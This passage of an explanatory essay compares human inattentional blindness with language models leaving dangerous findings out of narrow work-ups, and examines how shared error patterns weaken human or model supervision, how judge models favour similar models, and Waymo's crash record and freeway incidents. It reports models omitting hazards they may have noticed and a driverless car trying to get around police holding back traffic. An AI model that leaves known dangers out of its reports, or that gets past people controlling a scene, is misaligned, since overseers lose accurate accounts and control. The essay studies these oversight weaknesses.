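People may also see more than they report. *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* (Nartker, Firestone and colleagues, 2025) describes five experiments with about 25,000 participants. In one, a red line appeared unexpectedly on the left or right of the screen while people judged the arms of a cross. Of those who said they had noticed nothing unusual, 63.6 percent still chose the correct side, about what we would expect if a quarter of them knew the side and the rest guessed. In another experiment, 29 percent of people denied noticing an object that was there, while only 7 percent claimed to have noticed one that wasn't. Some human inattentional blindness may therefore be a failure to report, and Shin believes the same of the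 models' omissions.

### Remedies for people and for models

If a model's problem is that it reports too narrowly, a broader request may fix it. In Shin's text cases, the open instruction recovered nearly every finding. But Shin replaced the narrow task with that instruction, so we don't know how well it would work to add "and anything else dangerous" to a request for a nodule work-up.

A general warning helps people less. In Smithsonian Magazine's *But Did You See the Gorilla?*, Daniel Simons describes his 2010 sequel to the video. Viewers knew to expect a gorilla, and watched for it so closely that they overlooked other unexpected events. A specific warning can work well, as it did for the MRI scans, but only if someone knows what to warn about.

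Some human remedies would do nothing for a model. *Why we still miss breast cancers* (2026) advises radiologists to take short breaks and limit their use of phones while reading scans. It also suggests using AI as a second reader, because fatigue and distraction don't affect it. That is a real advantage, but GPT-4o was neither tired nor distracted when it left out the star every time. (Shin tested general-purpose models, not the specialised programs that read mammograms.)

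A developer could train a model to report dangers whatever the task, and every copy would do so. Shin suspects that something in Opus 4.8's training had this effect. Training people may not work as well. Hults and colleagues doubt that training or expertise improves people's ability to notice truly unexpected things. They cite an analysis of 38 articles that found little connection between noticing such things and standard measures of cognitive ability, so hiring people who score well on those measures probably wouldn't help either.

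A second reviewer with a different goal could help both people and models. Hults and colleagues suggest this for medicine, and Shin tried it with models. GPT-4o mini had mentioned none of the dangerous findings in 24 work-ups. Shin gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 each work-up with the original case and told it to flag anything critical that was missing. It flagged all 24. In 24 other cases with no second danger, it raised three false alerts.

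### How shared mistakes weaken supervision

A person who checks a model's work can correct only the mistakes that they don't both make. Suppose a person and a model each miss 2 percent of hazards. If their misses are independent, both miss 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.04 percent. If they tend to miss the same ones, the figure depends on their error consistency, κ, which measures agreement about which items they get wrong beyond what chance predicts. When both miss a share *m* of hazards,

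share that both miss = *m*² + κ*m*(1 − *m*)

With κ at 0.5, the share of hazards that both miss is 0.0004 + 0.5 × 0.0196 = 0.0102, or 1.02 percent, about 25 times the share with κ at 0. The table shows the results for 100,000 hazards, of which the model misses 2,000.

| Error consistency (κ) | Hazards that both miss | Model's misses that the person catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 1,960 |
| 0.1 | 236 | 1,764 |
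| 0.3 | 628 | 1,372 |
| 0.5 | 1,020 | 980 |
| 1 | 2,000 | 0 |

The person is equally accurate in every row, but catches half as many of the model's misses when κ is 0.5 as when it is 0. A less accurate supervisor can be more useful if their mistakes differ from the model's. Someone who missed 30 percent of hazards, independently of the model, would leave 0.02 × 0.3 = 0.6 percent undetected, which is less than the accurate supervisor would leave at a κ of 0.5 (though responding to the less accurate supervisor's false alarms could be expensive).

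The gap in error consistency between people and image classifiers is an advantage when a model is used to check for hazards a person has missed. In the 2021 study, people's mistakes overlapped more with other people's than with any model's. If the same held for real hazards, a model would catch more of what a person missed than an equally accurate second person would. But the study used altered pictures of everyday objects, and the results could be quite different for tumours or roadworks.

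People and models that work together can also end up making the same mistakes. Shin cites an experiment in which physicians who received inaccurate advice about chest X-rays performed about 40 percent worse than those who received accurate advice. A supervisor who reads the model's answer before looking at the scan may therefore repeat its mistakes. Asking both the same narrow question can have a similar effect. A radiologist and a model asked only about a nodule might both fail to report a pneumothorax, even if one didn't notice it and the other didn't mention it.

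### When one model checks another

Developers also use language models to grade and train other language models. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) studied how similarity between models affects these uses. They extended error consistency to count two different wrong answers as a disagreement and to use the probabilities a model gives to each answer. If one model gives an option 49 percent and another gives it 51 percent, they then count as almost alike, even if their top choices differ.

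Nine models judged written answers from 39 models to difficult exam questions, without an answer key. They gave higher marks to models that resembled them, with an average correlation of 0.84 between similarity and marks. Accuracy explains part of this, because accurate models tend to resemble good judges. After Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy, the correlations were between 0.35 and 0.65. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71 percent of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from the same family, as correct, but only 67 percent of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On the multiple-choice version, Llama was more accurate, with 51 percent right compared with 41 percent for the smaller Qwen model.

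Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models and found that more capable ones made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. If that trend continues, the models best able to check each other's work will also miss more of the same errors. The evidence is correlational. Goel and colleagues say that proving a causal effect would require making a model less similar to others without making it worse, which is an open problem.

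Shin's successful second reviewer came from a different company than the first model and had different instructions. The instructions alone may explain its success, because GPT-4o mini itself mentioned nearly all the dangerous findings when asked for everything significant. Changing the question would help much less with the mistakes that Goel and colleagues studied, where two models give the same wrong answer to the same question.

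### Evidence from use

A passenger or patient can't judge from a system's human-likeness how often or how badly it fails in the conditions where people use it. Waymo's driverless taxis have produced an unusually large amount of direct evidence about such failures. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports the company's own figures for more than 270 million miles of driving up to June 2026. Waymo's cars had 82 percent fewer crashes causing injury than comparable human drivers, and 95 percent fewer causing serious injury or death.

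An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety also found that Waymo's cars crashed less often than human drivers. According to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026), the cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles over about 50 million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers. But the difference varied widely by city. ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026) reports that the cars' crash rate was 76 percent lower than that of human drivers in Phoenix, 71 percent lower in Los Angeles and only 35 percent lower in San Francisco.

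On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars drove into a section of freeway near Burlingame, California, that was closed for construction. In a separate incident, another Waymo car tried to get around police cars that were holding back traffic. Six days later, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company's driverless cars from freeways, calling their operation there an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo said there were no injuries or collisions.

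Both the crash figures and the regulator's concern can be right, because an average can hide a rare failure. At 1.28 crashes per million miles, the cars would have 64 crashes in 50 million miles, compared with 203 at the human rate. With five more crashes caused by failures at roadworks, their crash rate would still be 66 percent lower than the human rate, instead of 68 percent. Crash counts also leave out cases where a car enters a closure without hitting anyone, though the same mistake could kill a road worker on another day. Regulators therefore need to know how often the cars enter closures, how often they encounter them, and how often human drivers make the same mistake.

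A driving record also depends on much more than perception. The car that tried to get around the police had presumably detected vehicles in its way, but may have misjudged what they were doing or how to respond. Remote staff can help when a car has trouble, so a good record partly reflects their work. The software also keeps changing, and Bryan Reimer, a researcher at MIT who studies automated vehicles, told Sataua that this makes it hard to draw firm conclusions from miles driven by earlier versions. After similar incidents in May, Waymo made corrections and gradually resumed freeway rides from late July, but its cars kept entering construction zones.

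Human-like mistakes could still have one advantage on the road, because engineers design cones, signs and barriers around the mistakes that human drivers make. A car that fails differently may fail where nobody has put a safeguard. A driverless car also has no human supervisor on board to catch a mistake that a person wouldn't make. California will keep its restrictions until Waymo shows that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards.
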